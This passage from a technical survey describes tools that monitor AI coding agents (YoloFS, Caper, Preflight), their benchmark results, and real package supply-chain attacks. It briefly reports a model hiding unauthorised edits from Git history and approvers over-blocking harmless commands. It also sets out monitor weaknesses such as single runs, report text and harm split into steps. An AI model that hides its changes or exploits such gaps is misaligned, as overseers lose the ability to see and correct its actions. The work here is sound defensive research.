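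YoloFS controls reads with access rules. The user gives each file or folder a rule, such as allow, read-only, deny or ask, and a folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. When the rule is "ask", the kernel pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the process name. YoloFS records in its journal every access it refused or asked about, and every change to the rules. The review shows these records beside the file changes, so a refused attempt to read an SSH key appears there even though nothing on the disk changed.

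The review does not record reads that the rules allow outright. In the researchers' tests, agents needed no permission for files inside the project folder. With that setting, the build script from the earlier example could read the project's `.env` file without the read appearing in the review, unless the user had written a separate rule for that file. The coverage statement should therefore list the paths that the rules allowed outright.

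### Git, and a record outside the agent's reach

Many developers already review an agent's work with Git, the standard version-control tool, whose `git diff` command lists differences between the current files and a saved version. But Git tracks only selected files inside one project, so it misses harm outside the project folder, which appeared in 42% of the reported cases. It also skips files the project tells it to ignore, which are often large or hold secrets. For example, `git diff` doesn't show the change if an agent replaces an ignored `.env` file.

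Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can usually write to. In one of the 290 reports, an agent ran a delete command in the wrong directory and destroyed `.git` and at least 76 commits (saved versions) that existed nowhere else. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* adds that agents routinely run Git commands that erase uncommitted work, which Git alone cannot recover. Even normal use can mislead a reviewer, because each time the agent commits its work, it changes the version that `git diff` compares the files against. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on one of its models, describes a case where the model kept unauthorised edits out of Git's history. However, Anthropic attributes nearly all its serious incidents with the model to earlier versions.

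YoloFS avoids these problems by keeping its journal and stored files on the original filesystem, which the agent's commands cannot reach from inside the YoloFS view. It treats `.git` like any other folder, so if an agent damages the Git history, the user can reject the damage like any other staged change. This protection depends on the kernel and covers only files on the user's machine, so the journal does not record changes an agent makes to a remote database or cloud service.

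### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice that a command had done damage once they could see the command's effects. They wrote 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines, each with a routine command that also did something destructive, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. In three projects, the destructive code was in a single readable script. In the others, it was behind a Makefile (a file of build instructions), a chain of scripts or a compiled program. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, first on its own and then with YoloFS, which listed the changed files after each command. They did not ask the agent to look for damage.

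Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the other one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and returned to the previous snapshot in 8. In one case, it saw that a linting command, which should only check code for mistakes, had deleted two files. It found this unusual for a linter and went back to the snapshot.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent thought was normal. An installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with default settings, and a configuration fixer reset two settings files. The agent thought both results were what such tools should produce.

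The three misses suggest that a list of changed files is weakest at exposing harmful overwrites. In all eight tasks that the agent corrected, the command had deleted something. In only two tasks, the installer and the configuration fixer, had the command overwritten files without deleting any, and the agent accepted both results. Eleven tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a deleted README is conspicuous during a formatting job, while new contents in a settings file look like ordinary work for a tool that adjusts settings. Somebody who wanted to disguise harm in a net list would presumably overwrite files instead of deleting them.

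YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts all 11 tasks as "caught", because the three accepted changes were still in staging and a user could have rejected them. That is too generous. An automated driver operated the agents and no person reviewed the staged changes, so the experiment provides no evidence that anyone would have rejected them. Anthropic's testers mostly approved a dangerous command that was on the screen in full, which is a reason to doubt that users would. People might do better with a list of effects than with a command, but this experiment did not measure that.

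The eight corrections also depended on a cooperative agent, since the damage came from the project's scripts. A malicious agent would have no reason to undo damage it caused, which would leave only the user's review. None of the 11 tasks involved a leak, which staging cannot reverse. In a later comparison by Wu and colleagues, YoloFS left slightly more tasks harmed than no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%) because a credential cannot be recalled once a program has sent it.

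### Interruptions and overhead

A second set of 112 tasks measured the burden on the user. Each task required a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link (a file that points to another location).

| Setup | Tasks completed correctly | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
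| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS never prompted the user for work inside the project, while Claude Code on its own averaged 0.8 prompts per task. For files outside the project, YoloFS averaged 0.9 prompts per task and Claude Code averaged 1.1. Codex prompted as often as YoloFS overall, because it ran commands in a sandbox and asked only when a command had to run outside it.

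YoloFS's permission prompts are also more useful. Codex sometimes wraps a simple edit in a script of up to 330 characters, and if the user chooses "don't ask again", the resulting rule may cover every in-place edit or only that exact script. In YoloFS, the user's answer applies to a path, regardless of which command accesses it next.

The count includes only the times when an agent could not continue without the user. It leaves out the end-of-session review, where YoloFS moves much of the user's work. Single-operation tasks are little help in estimating how long that review would take after several hundred operations.

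YoloFS itself adds little delay. Its read and write speeds were within 2% of those of Ext4, a common Linux filesystem. Normal file operations did not slow down as snapshots accumulated, while OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. In a realistic test, the researchers built the Linux kernel, applied a series of changes with a rebuild after each, and committed the results. YoloFS took about as long as Ext4, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds for the final commit, which covered more than 100,000 files.

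A person cannot check 100,000 files one by one. Zhong and colleagues show a shorter format in the walkthrough on the project's website, which groups changes by folder in entries such as "src/ deleted (47 files)". Grouping works well when a whole folder has been deleted, but less well when a build writes one unexpected file among thousands of expected ones, because the extra file would change only the count in the folder's entry.

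## Caper: approving a command by its observed effects

With YoloFS, most of the checking happens at the end of a session, when the list of changes may be too long to read. Caper, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a language model to check changes throughout the session. Caper runs each of the agent's proposed shell commands in a sandbox, records what the command does and condenses the record into a short report. A separate model, the approver, then decides whether those effects fit the user's task, and Caper keeps or discards them accordingly.

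Running the command first matters because the same text can have different effects. In Wu and colleagues' example, `make clean && make`, which is routinely used to delete old build files and compile again, removes only the `build/` folder in one project but deletes the source code and Git history in another with a different Makefile.

### From snapshot to verdict

Each task has its own Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. When the agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container. It then runs the command in the container with a time limit, using `strace`, a standard Linux tool, to log system calls. The log covers every process the command starts, including scripts called by other scripts. Caper holds back the command's output in the meantime because it could disclose a secret.

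If the approver allows the command, Caper deletes the snapshot, keeps the container in its current state and passes the output to the agent. Because the command has run exactly once, the user gets the same effects that the approver judged, which a rehearsal followed by a real run would not guarantee. If the approver blocks the command, Caper discards the container and starts a new one from the snapshot. It then sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to retry the same operation in another form.

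Restoring a snapshot cannot recall data that has left the container, so Caper disables the network. If a program tries to connect, the trace still records the attempt, the destination and the process responsible. But a command that needs the network fails, and the report cannot cover what it would have done with a connection. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved sources such as package registries, because whatever these sources send stays in the container and disappears if Caper restores the snapshot. *Tether* (2026) describes a later system that holds each outgoing request at a proxy, a program between the sandbox and the internet. The proxy records the destination and, where possible, the contents, and forwards the request only if a policy permits it.

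### Condensing the trace

A typical command produces tens of kilobytes of trace, mostly from loading libraries and checking settings. To remove some of this noise, Caper runs a probe when the container starts, records the accesses that the shell and the tracer make on their own, and subtracts them from later traces.

From what remains, Caper keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts and user-visible output. It finds the file changes by comparing the workspace before and after the command, and takes the rest from the trace. The report therefore covers both net changes and transient effects, but it measures net changes only against the state just before this one command. For small text files, it includes a diff of the lines removed and added, up to a size limit. Caper withholds the contents of files at paths that normally hold secrets.

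An output or network line in the report also lists possible sources, which are files from the project or a credential location that the same process read before it wrote output or tried to send data. The report labels this link "same actor, read before consequence", which is accurate because the rule establishes the order of events, not data flow. A program that loads `.env` and then prints "done" gets the same link as one that prints a password from it.

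Caper lists the reading of a credential on its own line, even if no other effect follows. It calls this a protected read and uses the label for `.env` files, credential stores and files that look like private keys. When the output matches a known credential pattern, such as the header of a private key, the report gives the type of credential but never its value, to avoid exposing the secret further.

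The line shows only that a command read the file, which many harmless commands do. Web applications routinely load `.env` when they start, and a developer who asks an agent to run the test suite may well expect it to use those settings. The approver has to decide whether the task called for the read.

The report has a target size of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and a hard cap of 8 KiB. If it exceeds the target, Caper first groups the sources by directory, then reduces them to counts, and finally summarises the file changes. It never cuts the coverage statement, which records the event counts, whether the command finished, which network responses were simulated, and what remains uncertain. In the SABER benchmark, described below, the median report was 0.9 KB and the median raw trace was 62.5 KB.

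### The dependency check

The `check-deps.py` script from the first section produced 165 KB of trace. Caper reduced this to a 3.4 KB report with the following content:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Execution | Partial failure |
| Protected read | `.env` |
| Output | 165 bytes, with `.env` and `scripts/check-deps.py` as possible sources |
| Network | Attempts to reach three endpoints on port 53, 16 connections each, all failed |
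| Lasting file changes | None |
| Coverage | 353 file facts, three processes |

The approver blocked the command, with a stated confidence of 0.98, because reading a credential file and attempting external connections went beyond a dependency check. It did not need to read the script or know what the 165 bytes were.

The attempt to reach port 53 is weaker evidence than it looks. That port is normally used to look up host names, so the script probably never tried to contact its real destination. If so, disabling the network kept the secret in the container but also kept the destination's name out of the report. A proxy that answered the lookup would have shown more of what the script tried to do.

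The approver, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in the main experiments, receives this report along with the user's task, the raw command and the earlier dialogue, including shortened command outputs. Its instructions are to consider separately whether the effects exceed the task, touch credentials, change security controls, or arrange for something to run later, for instance at the next commit or startup. The report is an effect-based summary by the standard of the first section, but the approver's full input mixes effects and prose.

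### SABER and YoloFS-Ext

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks set in small project workspaces. Wu and colleagues used the 682 that need only a shell. In 275 of these, a file or a tool's output contains hostile instructions. In another 174, there is no attack, but the agent can take a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small migration would do. The remaining 233 have a warning somewhere in the workspace, such as a configuration file showing that the database is in production use.

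Fixed rules and a language model together determine whether a SABER run ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues checked the verdicts, they found false alarms, such as a search for the text "scp" that the rules had counted as running `scp`, a program for copying files between machines. They corrected the rules and applied the new version to every system. Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0% against 16.0% for the next-best existing system, so its lead does not depend on the developers' changes to the grading of their own system.

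The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, extends the hidden-damage tasks of Zhong and colleagues. Wu and colleagues took 13 small projects from the YoloFS repository, two more than the YoloFS paper had used, and rewrote the tool that the agent is asked to run in each task. The rewritten tool does its job but also deletes a file not mentioned in the request, or overwrites it with a stub such as `// removed`. The harmful step is in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. This gave 102 dangerous tasks, half with deletions and half with overwrites.

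Every dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request, command and project files. Only the tool's code differs. In the deployment project, for example, both versions of `run.sh` create the requested files, but the dangerous version has one extra line that overwrites `src/app.js`. A program checks the final files to decide whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Wu and colleagues also ran all 204 tools to confirm that each behaved as labelled.

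The twins separate seeing an effect from being suspicious. An approver that blocks every unfamiliar script would stop all the harm and look excellent on dangerous tasks alone. But if its input is the same for a task and its twin, then apart from chance

$$P(\text{block} \mid \text{dangerous}) = P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe twin}),$$

and stricter instructions can only raise both sides together. The equation breaks only if the approver receives something that depends on the tool's code, either because the agent has printed the code or because somebody has observed what it does.

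### Results

All the systems below used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent model and ran each task once. CARE checks commands against fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are language models trained to classify unsafe requests or actions. Claude Code's auto mode ran inside Claude Code, and Wu and colleagues also tested Caper there in place of the built-in classifier.

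| System | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Harmful command blocked | Safe twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
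| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The five existing approvers that judge text behaved almost exactly as the equation predicts. None blocked the harmful commands noticeably more often than the harmless ones. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no approval. It blocked 39% of all commands on YoloFS-Ext but rarely the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before using them. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked one of 102 harmless twins.

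These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The 95% interval for the harm rate on YoloFS-Ext is 4.0% to 14.7% for Caper and 26.7% to 44.9% for YoloFS, the best of the six existing systems. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, since they treat the 102 tasks as independent when each project appears in up to eight versions. The false-block rate could plausibly be as high as 5.3%.

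YoloFS shows the agent the same kind of file changes but leaves the agent to judge them. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66, three of which ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never went back. Caper's advantage here comes from who judges the evidence and when. The comparison is slightly unfair to YoloFS, though, because Wu and colleagues scored the staged files as the user would receive them, and the user could still reject those files.

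The comparison inside Claude Code is the fairest test against a deployed product, because auto mode and Caper used the same agent and approver models there. On SABER, Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%, a smaller reduction than on YoloFS-Ext, and the two intervals overlap slightly. Much of the reduction came from tasks about leaking information, where harm fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. The protected-read line may explain this, but Wu and colleagues did not test the report without it. In three of the eight harm categories, including data destruction, Caper did slightly worse than auto mode, by about one to four tasks each.

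On SABER, the agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without approval and 48.6% with Caper, while the share it safely refused or paused rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, but SABER has no twins, so the number of necessary blocks is unknown. The 1.0% false-block rate therefore applies only to tools that delete or overwrite files. It doesn't measure false alarms about credential reads, because no YoloFS-Ext twin reads a credential for a good reason.

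An agent can still finish its task after a command is blocked. In the `./tool` case, which auto mode had allowed, Caper reported that `src/app.js` had shrunk from 29 bytes to 11 and showed the replaced line. The approver blocked the command, and the agent deployed the project by copying the source files itself. In the migration case, the report showed only that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, because content diffs cover only text files. The approver correctly took this as a loss of data with no backup, but routine compaction can also shrink a database, so the same report could have led it to block a harmless migration.

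### Observed and predicted effects

To find out which parts of the approver's input mattered, Wu and colleagues changed them one at a time on YoloFS-Ext.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
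| Full dialogue and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without content diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Weaker approver, full dialogue | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker approver, full dialogue and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Having a model predict a command's effects is less trouble than running the command to observe them. Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the command, the working directory and any files the command referred to, following references up to three levels deep. Four tasks were harmed with predicted effects and eight with observed effects, a difference that may be chance. But the approver blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins when given predicted effects, compared with one when given observed effects. With predictions, it blocked every safe twin that was a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read, and nearly half of those that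 were readable scripts.

Observing a command's effects helped this approver mainly by letting it approve harmless commands. A reviewer can prevent most harm by refusing anything that might be dangerous, but users soon switch off a reviewer that refuses half their ordinary work. The gap of more than 60 percentage points is the best-supported result in these tests.

In the table, the approver did best when given the command and its observed effects, with almost no prose. It let one dangerous task end in harm and blocked no twins. When the dialogue was added, it let eight end in harm. The numbers are small, the intervals overlap, and each task ran only once, so these results don't establish that the dialogue gave the approver excuses for bad effects, as descriptions did in the experiments on code review.

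Even if the difference is real, it would not justify removing the user's request from what the approver sees. An approver that didn't see the request still recognised almost all the harm, because changes such as replacing a source file with `// removed` look wrong whatever the user asked for. Wu and colleagues had also excluded tasks where the request could cover the damage, such as a deployment that copies the source and deletes the original. Two models given the tool's full code and all the file changes judged every task correctly in 1,224 calls. YoloFS-Ext therefore tests whether an approver can see the harm, and hardly tests its judgement. SABER's tasks often depend on context. For example, deleting a database may be fine in development and a disaster in production, but the report may show the same line in both cases.

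Removing the content diffs raised the number of harmed tasks from eight to 14. That difference alone could be chance, but the increase was in overwrite tasks, as one would expect. Harmed overwrite tasks rose from three to ten, while harmed deletion tasks fell from five to four. Without a diff, a deletion is still obvious, but an overwrite appears only as a change in file size. The agents using YoloFS had the same difficulty with overwrites.

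The weaker approver is the most worrying case. The report of observed effects reduced its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmed tasks rose from 26 to 34. That rise could be due to chance, so the test doesn't prove that the report made matters worse, but it does show that the report failed to help this model prevent harm. A plausible explanation is that the model had been blocking unfamiliar commands out of general caution, and that an accurate, orderly list of effects gave it false assurance without helping it recognise damage.

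### Names and text inside the report

Caper's report includes the names that a program's author chose for hosts, files and scripts. A content diff can also copy several lines of someone else's text into the approver's input.

A model's verdict can depend on a command's name alone when the model has little other information. In YoloFS-Ext, the readable scripts run as `./run.sh`, the compiled programs as `./tool`, and both kinds of Makefile task as `make go`. The approver that received only the command blocked all 50 safe twins called `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only three of the 52 called `make go`, even though the operations behind these commands were the same. When the approver also received the observed effects, it blocked none of these twins.

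Structured evidence does not always have this result. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had language models look for attacks in system logs and examined 19 false alarms that many of the models shared. In 18 of them, the models had relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or processes. GPT-5, for instance, treated a scheduled task as suspicious partly because it ran a file called `DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat`. A reassuring name could presumably make harmful activity look harmless, but false alarms cannot show how often this happens.

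Caper limits the influence of this text. It takes effect types, sizes and counts from the trace or the file comparison, so an author cannot relabel a deletion as a backup. The size cap limits how much foreign text can reach the approver, and the redaction rules remove the contents of sensitive files. The approver also has a standing instruction not to obey anything written in the report.

Instructions of this kind worked unevenly in the code-review experiments, but removing more text would make harmful changes harder to catch. The content diff includes the most text written by others, but it also revealed most of the harmful overwrites. The diffs in these tests were easy to interpret because nobody had written the new contents to look reasonable. If a harmful edit to a settings file resembled a sensible one, the diff would show the edit accurately and the approver could still accept it.

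### One run, in a closed container

The report describes a single execution. A program whose behaviour depends on the time, chance or its environment may act differently in another run, and the coverage statement cannot list effects that did not occur. If an approved command leaves behind a program that runs later without the agent calling it, such as at startup, Caper records the new file but not what the program eventually does.

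Caper can also observe and reverse only local effects. It can restore the container's files, but if a deployment left the network open, a request to a cloud service would take effect before the approver decided. Wu and colleagues therefore consider isolation a requirement of the design. The design suits builds and file operations better than tasks meant to change a remote system.

Caper does not handle file edits that the agent makes through its own editing tool. Wu and colleagues leave these to the program that runs the agent, because the tool call already states what the edit will do. If an edit adds harmful code, Caper can observe the effects when a later command runs that code. But it never reports on an edit that is harmful in itself, such as one that weakens a setting in a configuration file.

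Neither benchmark contained an adversary who knew about Caper and adapted to it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such an adversary might exploit the single execution, the text in the report or the fact that Caper evaluates commands one at a time. The low harm rates therefore apply to agents that make mistakes and to tools whose authors had not planned for this kind of inspection. Even without an adversary, each approved command becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a harmful change made in small steps may never appear whole in any of Caper's reports, although it would in YoloFS's session list.

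The extra checking was quick and inexpensive in the experiments. Caper added about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one, on top of the approver's decision, which took roughly three seconds with or without the report. The total cost per SABER task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents. However, the workspaces were small, and scanning a large codebase before and after every command would presumably take longer.

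## Preflight: new endpoints, credential reads and processes between two versions

Caper records what happens while a command runs. This is of limited use when the command installs a package update, because much of the package's code runs only later, when an application calls it. Preflight, built by Jandali and colleagues, tests this later behaviour. It runs an old and a new version of a Python package through the functions that one application uses, and reports what only the new version did.

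Preflight is meant to catch attacks on established packages. An attacker who gains control of a package's publishing account can release a harmful version under a trusted name, and projects that always install the latest version pick it up automatically. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models from many providers. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, quarantined the harmful versions after two and a half hours. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in that time.

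OpenSSF's *Package Analysis*, an older open-source project, records the files a package accesses, the addresses it connects to and the commands it runs, and tracks how these change over time. It examines packages on their own, whereas a Preflight result applies to one application.

### From an application to a test

Preflight first reads the application's source code and lists the packages it imports and the functions it refers to. It takes the exact version of each package from the project's lock file and rejects any package without a fixed version.

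A language model (OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini) then writes a harness, a short test program that calls every function on the list. A separate program accepts the harness only if it is valid Python, has at most 100 lines and calls all the listed functions. Otherwise the model gets one chance to revise it. The model does not choose the packages, set the sandbox's rules or see the resulting traces. In the tests described below, the model wrote nine harnesses, five of which needed a revision, for about three US cents in total.

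Preflight installs each version in a restricted container and runs the harness there. Like Caper, it traces system calls. It also captures network traffic and compares the files before and after. An internal server called a sinkhole handles the package's network requests, so Preflight can record the host name a program asked for. Caper disables the network, which would probably have hidden that name.

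### The fingerprint and the delta

Process numbers, temporary folders and installer activity vary from run to run, so Preflight reduces each trace to a behavioural fingerprint with five kinds of entry:

- network endpoints, meaning the addresses that the package tried to reach
- reads of sensitive environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts and which often hold passwords and keys
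- lasting file writes
- other programs that the package started
- broad classes of system call

The delta is the set difference between the two fingerprints:

$$\Delta_A = F(P_v, A) \setminus F(P_b, A).$$

Here *A* is the application, $P_v$ is the version under test and $P_b$ is the baseline version. F(*P*, *A*) is the fingerprint of version *P* when it runs through the functions *A* uses. The formula is the one for $\Delta^{+}$ in the first section with the application added. It has no counterpart for behaviour that disappears, so it would not show that an update had stopped writing an audit log.

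The attack on Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images, makes a simple example. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the compromised versions downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software whenever an application created a YOLO model, the library's main object. Let *A* be an application that creates one, and let *N* be everything that both versions do in the process. Then

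$$F(8.3.40, A) = N, \qquad F(8.3.41, A) = N \cup \{\text{new endpoint},\ \text{curl}\},$$

$$\Delta_A = \{\text{new endpoint},\ \text{curl}\}.$$

*N* cancels out, however long it is, and the reviewer learns that creating a model now contacts a new address and starts `curl`, a standard download tool. Preflight's actual output listed three endpoints and three paths to `curl`. The paths probably come from a single search for the tool in several folders.

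Checking the public source code or the release's origin would not have exposed this attack. The miner was not in the project's GitHub repository. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attackers had tampered with a cache used during the build, and the first harmful releases went out through the project's normal publishing workflow.

The fingerprint omits some information that a reviewer might want. It is a set, so it doesn't record the order or number of effects, and one connection looks the same as a thousand. It also omits what the package sent. If the old version already contacted a host and the new one starts sending passwords there, the delta has no new endpoint. The fingerprint also doesn't fully record whether an effect occurred during installation, on import or in a function call. This matters because a download is less surprising during installation than during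 the creation of a model. A reviewer can still open the raw traces, but needs a reason to do so.

### Four attacks in five contexts

Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on four real attacks. For each, they wrote down in advance which kinds of effect they expected. They tested LiteLLM with two applications.

| Application context | Versions compared | Critical findings | Expected findings observed | Verdict |
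|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, client | 1.82.6 to 1.82.7 | None | – | Clean |
| LiteLLM, proxy server | 1.82.6 to 1.82.7 | 2 endpoints, 12 programs | 1 of 3 | Malicious |
| Ultralytics | 8.3.40 to 8.3.41 | 3 endpoints, 3 paths to `curl` | 2 of 2 | Malicious |
| ctx | 0.1.2 to 0.2.2 | 3 endpoints | 1 of 2 | Malicious |
| DurableTask | No baseline | 3 endpoints | 0 of 2 | Malicious |

Fixed rules produced all five verdicts. Two or more critical findings mean "malicious", one means "suspicious" and none means "clean". A critical finding from static analysis of the package's code can override the count, but none did here. A larger model, gpt-5.4, was also supposed to weigh the evidence, but all five requests exceeded its input limit.

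Text written by an attacker cannot change how a fixed rule is applied, but a count of endpoints can still mislead. One of DurableTask's three endpoints was the attackers' server. The other two belonged to the sandbox: the sinkhole and Docker's name server, which translates host names into addresses. Preflight also counted three endpoints for ctx, a small Python library that an attacker took over in 2022, although the code published in Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* contacts only one host. The others may also have been sandbox addresses. Without sandbox addresses, DurableTask would have had one critical finding and a verdict of "suspicious", and ctx perhaps the same. Preflight would still have stopped both applications, because it lets a program run only after a clean verdict. But a reviewer who reads only the verdict would think the evidence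 was stronger than it is.

Preflight missed five of the nine expected findings. Two were reads of environment variables, in LiteLLM and ctx, the only such reads the researchers had expected. The read in ctx must have taken place, because the harmful code builds its message from the environment variables before it contacts the host, and Preflight observed the contact. Preflight probably missed these reads because a program's environment variables are already in its memory when it starts, so reading them requires no system call. Whatever the cause, an empty credential line from Preflight is weak evidence that a package did not read any credentials.

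The sandbox caused some of the other misses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026) says that DurableTask, when imported, downloaded a second program that stole credentials and installed a background service. The sinkhole blocked the download, so Preflight recorded neither the expected file write nor the new process. As with Caper's disabled network, the report covered only the first step of the attack.

### A clean result covers only the code that ran

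LiteLLM 1.82.7 contained malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, part of a server that forwards other programs' requests to AI models, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). An application that uses LiteLLM only as a client never loads that file. Preflight's client test therefore found no critical differences from version 1.82.6, while its proxy test found 14.

The clean verdict was right for the client, but a reader could easily mistake it for a verdict on the package. To prevent this, Preflight issues a signed certificate that identifies the exact program and lock file it analysed. If a developer or an agent later changes the application to start the proxy server, the certificate no longer matches and the application needs a new test. The certificate cannot protect somebody who starts the proxy by hand from the same installation.

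The researchers planned only the client test in advance and added the proxy test as an exploratory one. Together, the tests show clearly how the result depends on the application, but they are weaker evidence that Preflight would have caught the attack in ordinary use, since that depends on how many applications run the proxy.

The next release, 1.82.8, added a file that made installing the package enough to trigger the attack (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The client test would presumably have exposed that version, though Jandali and colleagues did not try it.

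They did test how much it matters to call a package's functions rather than only import it. For Ultralytics and ctx, they ran both versions once with the full harness and once with a harness that only imported the package, keeping everything else the same. The verdict for both packages was malicious with the full harness and clean with the import-only harness, because each attack started only when the application created an object.

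Two cases are enough to show that an import test can miss an attack, but too few to estimate how often. DurableTask's harmful code ran on import, so an import test would have reached it. The experiment also doesn't show that Preflight needs a language model, since a hand-written harness that called the same functions might have worked as well.

Calling a function once does not necessarily run all of its code either. Jandali and colleagues note that Preflight can miss plugins, imports assembled at runtime, and code that runs only with particular inputs or in particular environments. Analysing the package's call chains could find some of these paths.

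### Choosing a baseline

For DurableTask, Jandali and colleagues compared the package with an empty set because they had no predecessor that they considered defensible. The formula then reduces to

$$\Delta_A = F(P_v, A) \setminus \varnothing = F(P_v, A),$$

and everything the package did counts as a finding. The result cannot establish that the attackers introduced any of it. A harmless package that looked up a single host name might have received the same verdict, with the name itself and the two sandbox addresses as its three endpoints.

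*Malicious durabletask on PyPI*, from the security company SafeDep, describes version 1.4.0 of April 2026 as legitimate, so that version could have served as a baseline. But comparing against it might not have removed the two sandbox addresses. If 1.4.0 made no network requests under the same harness, it would not have contacted the name server or the sinkhole, and both would still have appeared as new. Preflight would do better to exclude its own addresses during normalisation, much as Caper subtracts the accesses that its shell and tracer make.

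The version just before the one under test can also be a bad baseline. The attackers published three harmful versions of DurableTask within 35 minutes, and Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were both compromised. Comparing two consecutive harmful versions could therefore show no difference. The last version the project used before the update is usually a better baseline, provided there is a reason to trust it.

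A version number does not reliably identify a baseline. On 21 May 2022, the original ctx 0.1.2 disappeared from the registry, and four minutes later the attacker uploaded a harmful file labelled 0.1.2-1. Anyone who picked a baseline by its number could have compared one harmful file with another. Preflight's controlled comparisons identify each version by its hash, a short value computed from a file's contents.

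The LiteLLM baseline was unusually good. After the attack, the project checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 against its source repository and found them clean. On the day of the attack, however, a Preflight user would have had to assume that 1.82.6 was sound.

### One hundred harmless packages

Preflight also gave a clean verdict to all 100 harmless packages in a separate test. If its true false-positive rate were *p*, the chance of no false positives among 100 independent packages would be $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to roughly 3%. At that rate, a project that checks 200 updates a year could get about six false alarms.

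Even this bound applies only to packages and workloads like those tested, which the researchers selected from AI and data software. They do not say whether each package had a baseline. If the packages had none, the clean verdicts suggest that few or none of the workloads used the network, since a single lookup could have produced several critical findings. If they had baselines, few or no updates can have added a new endpoint. Either way, the test provides little evidence about the updates most likely to cause false alarms, such as a harmless new version that downloads its data from a different server.

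### What a new endpoint tells a reviewer

An attack in March 2025 shows the value of the endpoint line. The tool `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a proposed change touches, and many projects run it in their GitHub builds. An attacker altered it to leak the builds' passwords and keys. The harmful commit was titled "chore(deps): lock file maintenance", which describes a routine chore (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when its network monitor reported an unexpected endpoint.

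According to OSV, that endpoint was `gist.githubusercontent.com`, a GitHub address for sharing snippets of text. A reviewer who judged hosts by reputation would have accepted it, and it stood out only because the connection was unexpected. A baseline also helps against misleading, ordinary-looking names, because the comparison with an older version does not depend on how a name looks. The LiteLLM attackers sent stolen data to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain unconnected with the project, and DurableTask contacted `check.git-service.com`.

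The reviewer still has to decide whether the new endpoint is legitimate, and the line may not show the most important one. In the LiteLLM proxy test, the two endpoints rated critical were metadata addresses, presumably the ones cloud machines get credentials from. The domain that received the stolen data was not among the critical findings.

Some coding agents already produce a line like this. GitHub adds a warning to its Copilot agent's pull request when the agent's firewall blocks a connection, listing the address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning covers only blocked requests, so it omits data sent to hosts that the firewall allows.

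### From package updates to an agent's changes

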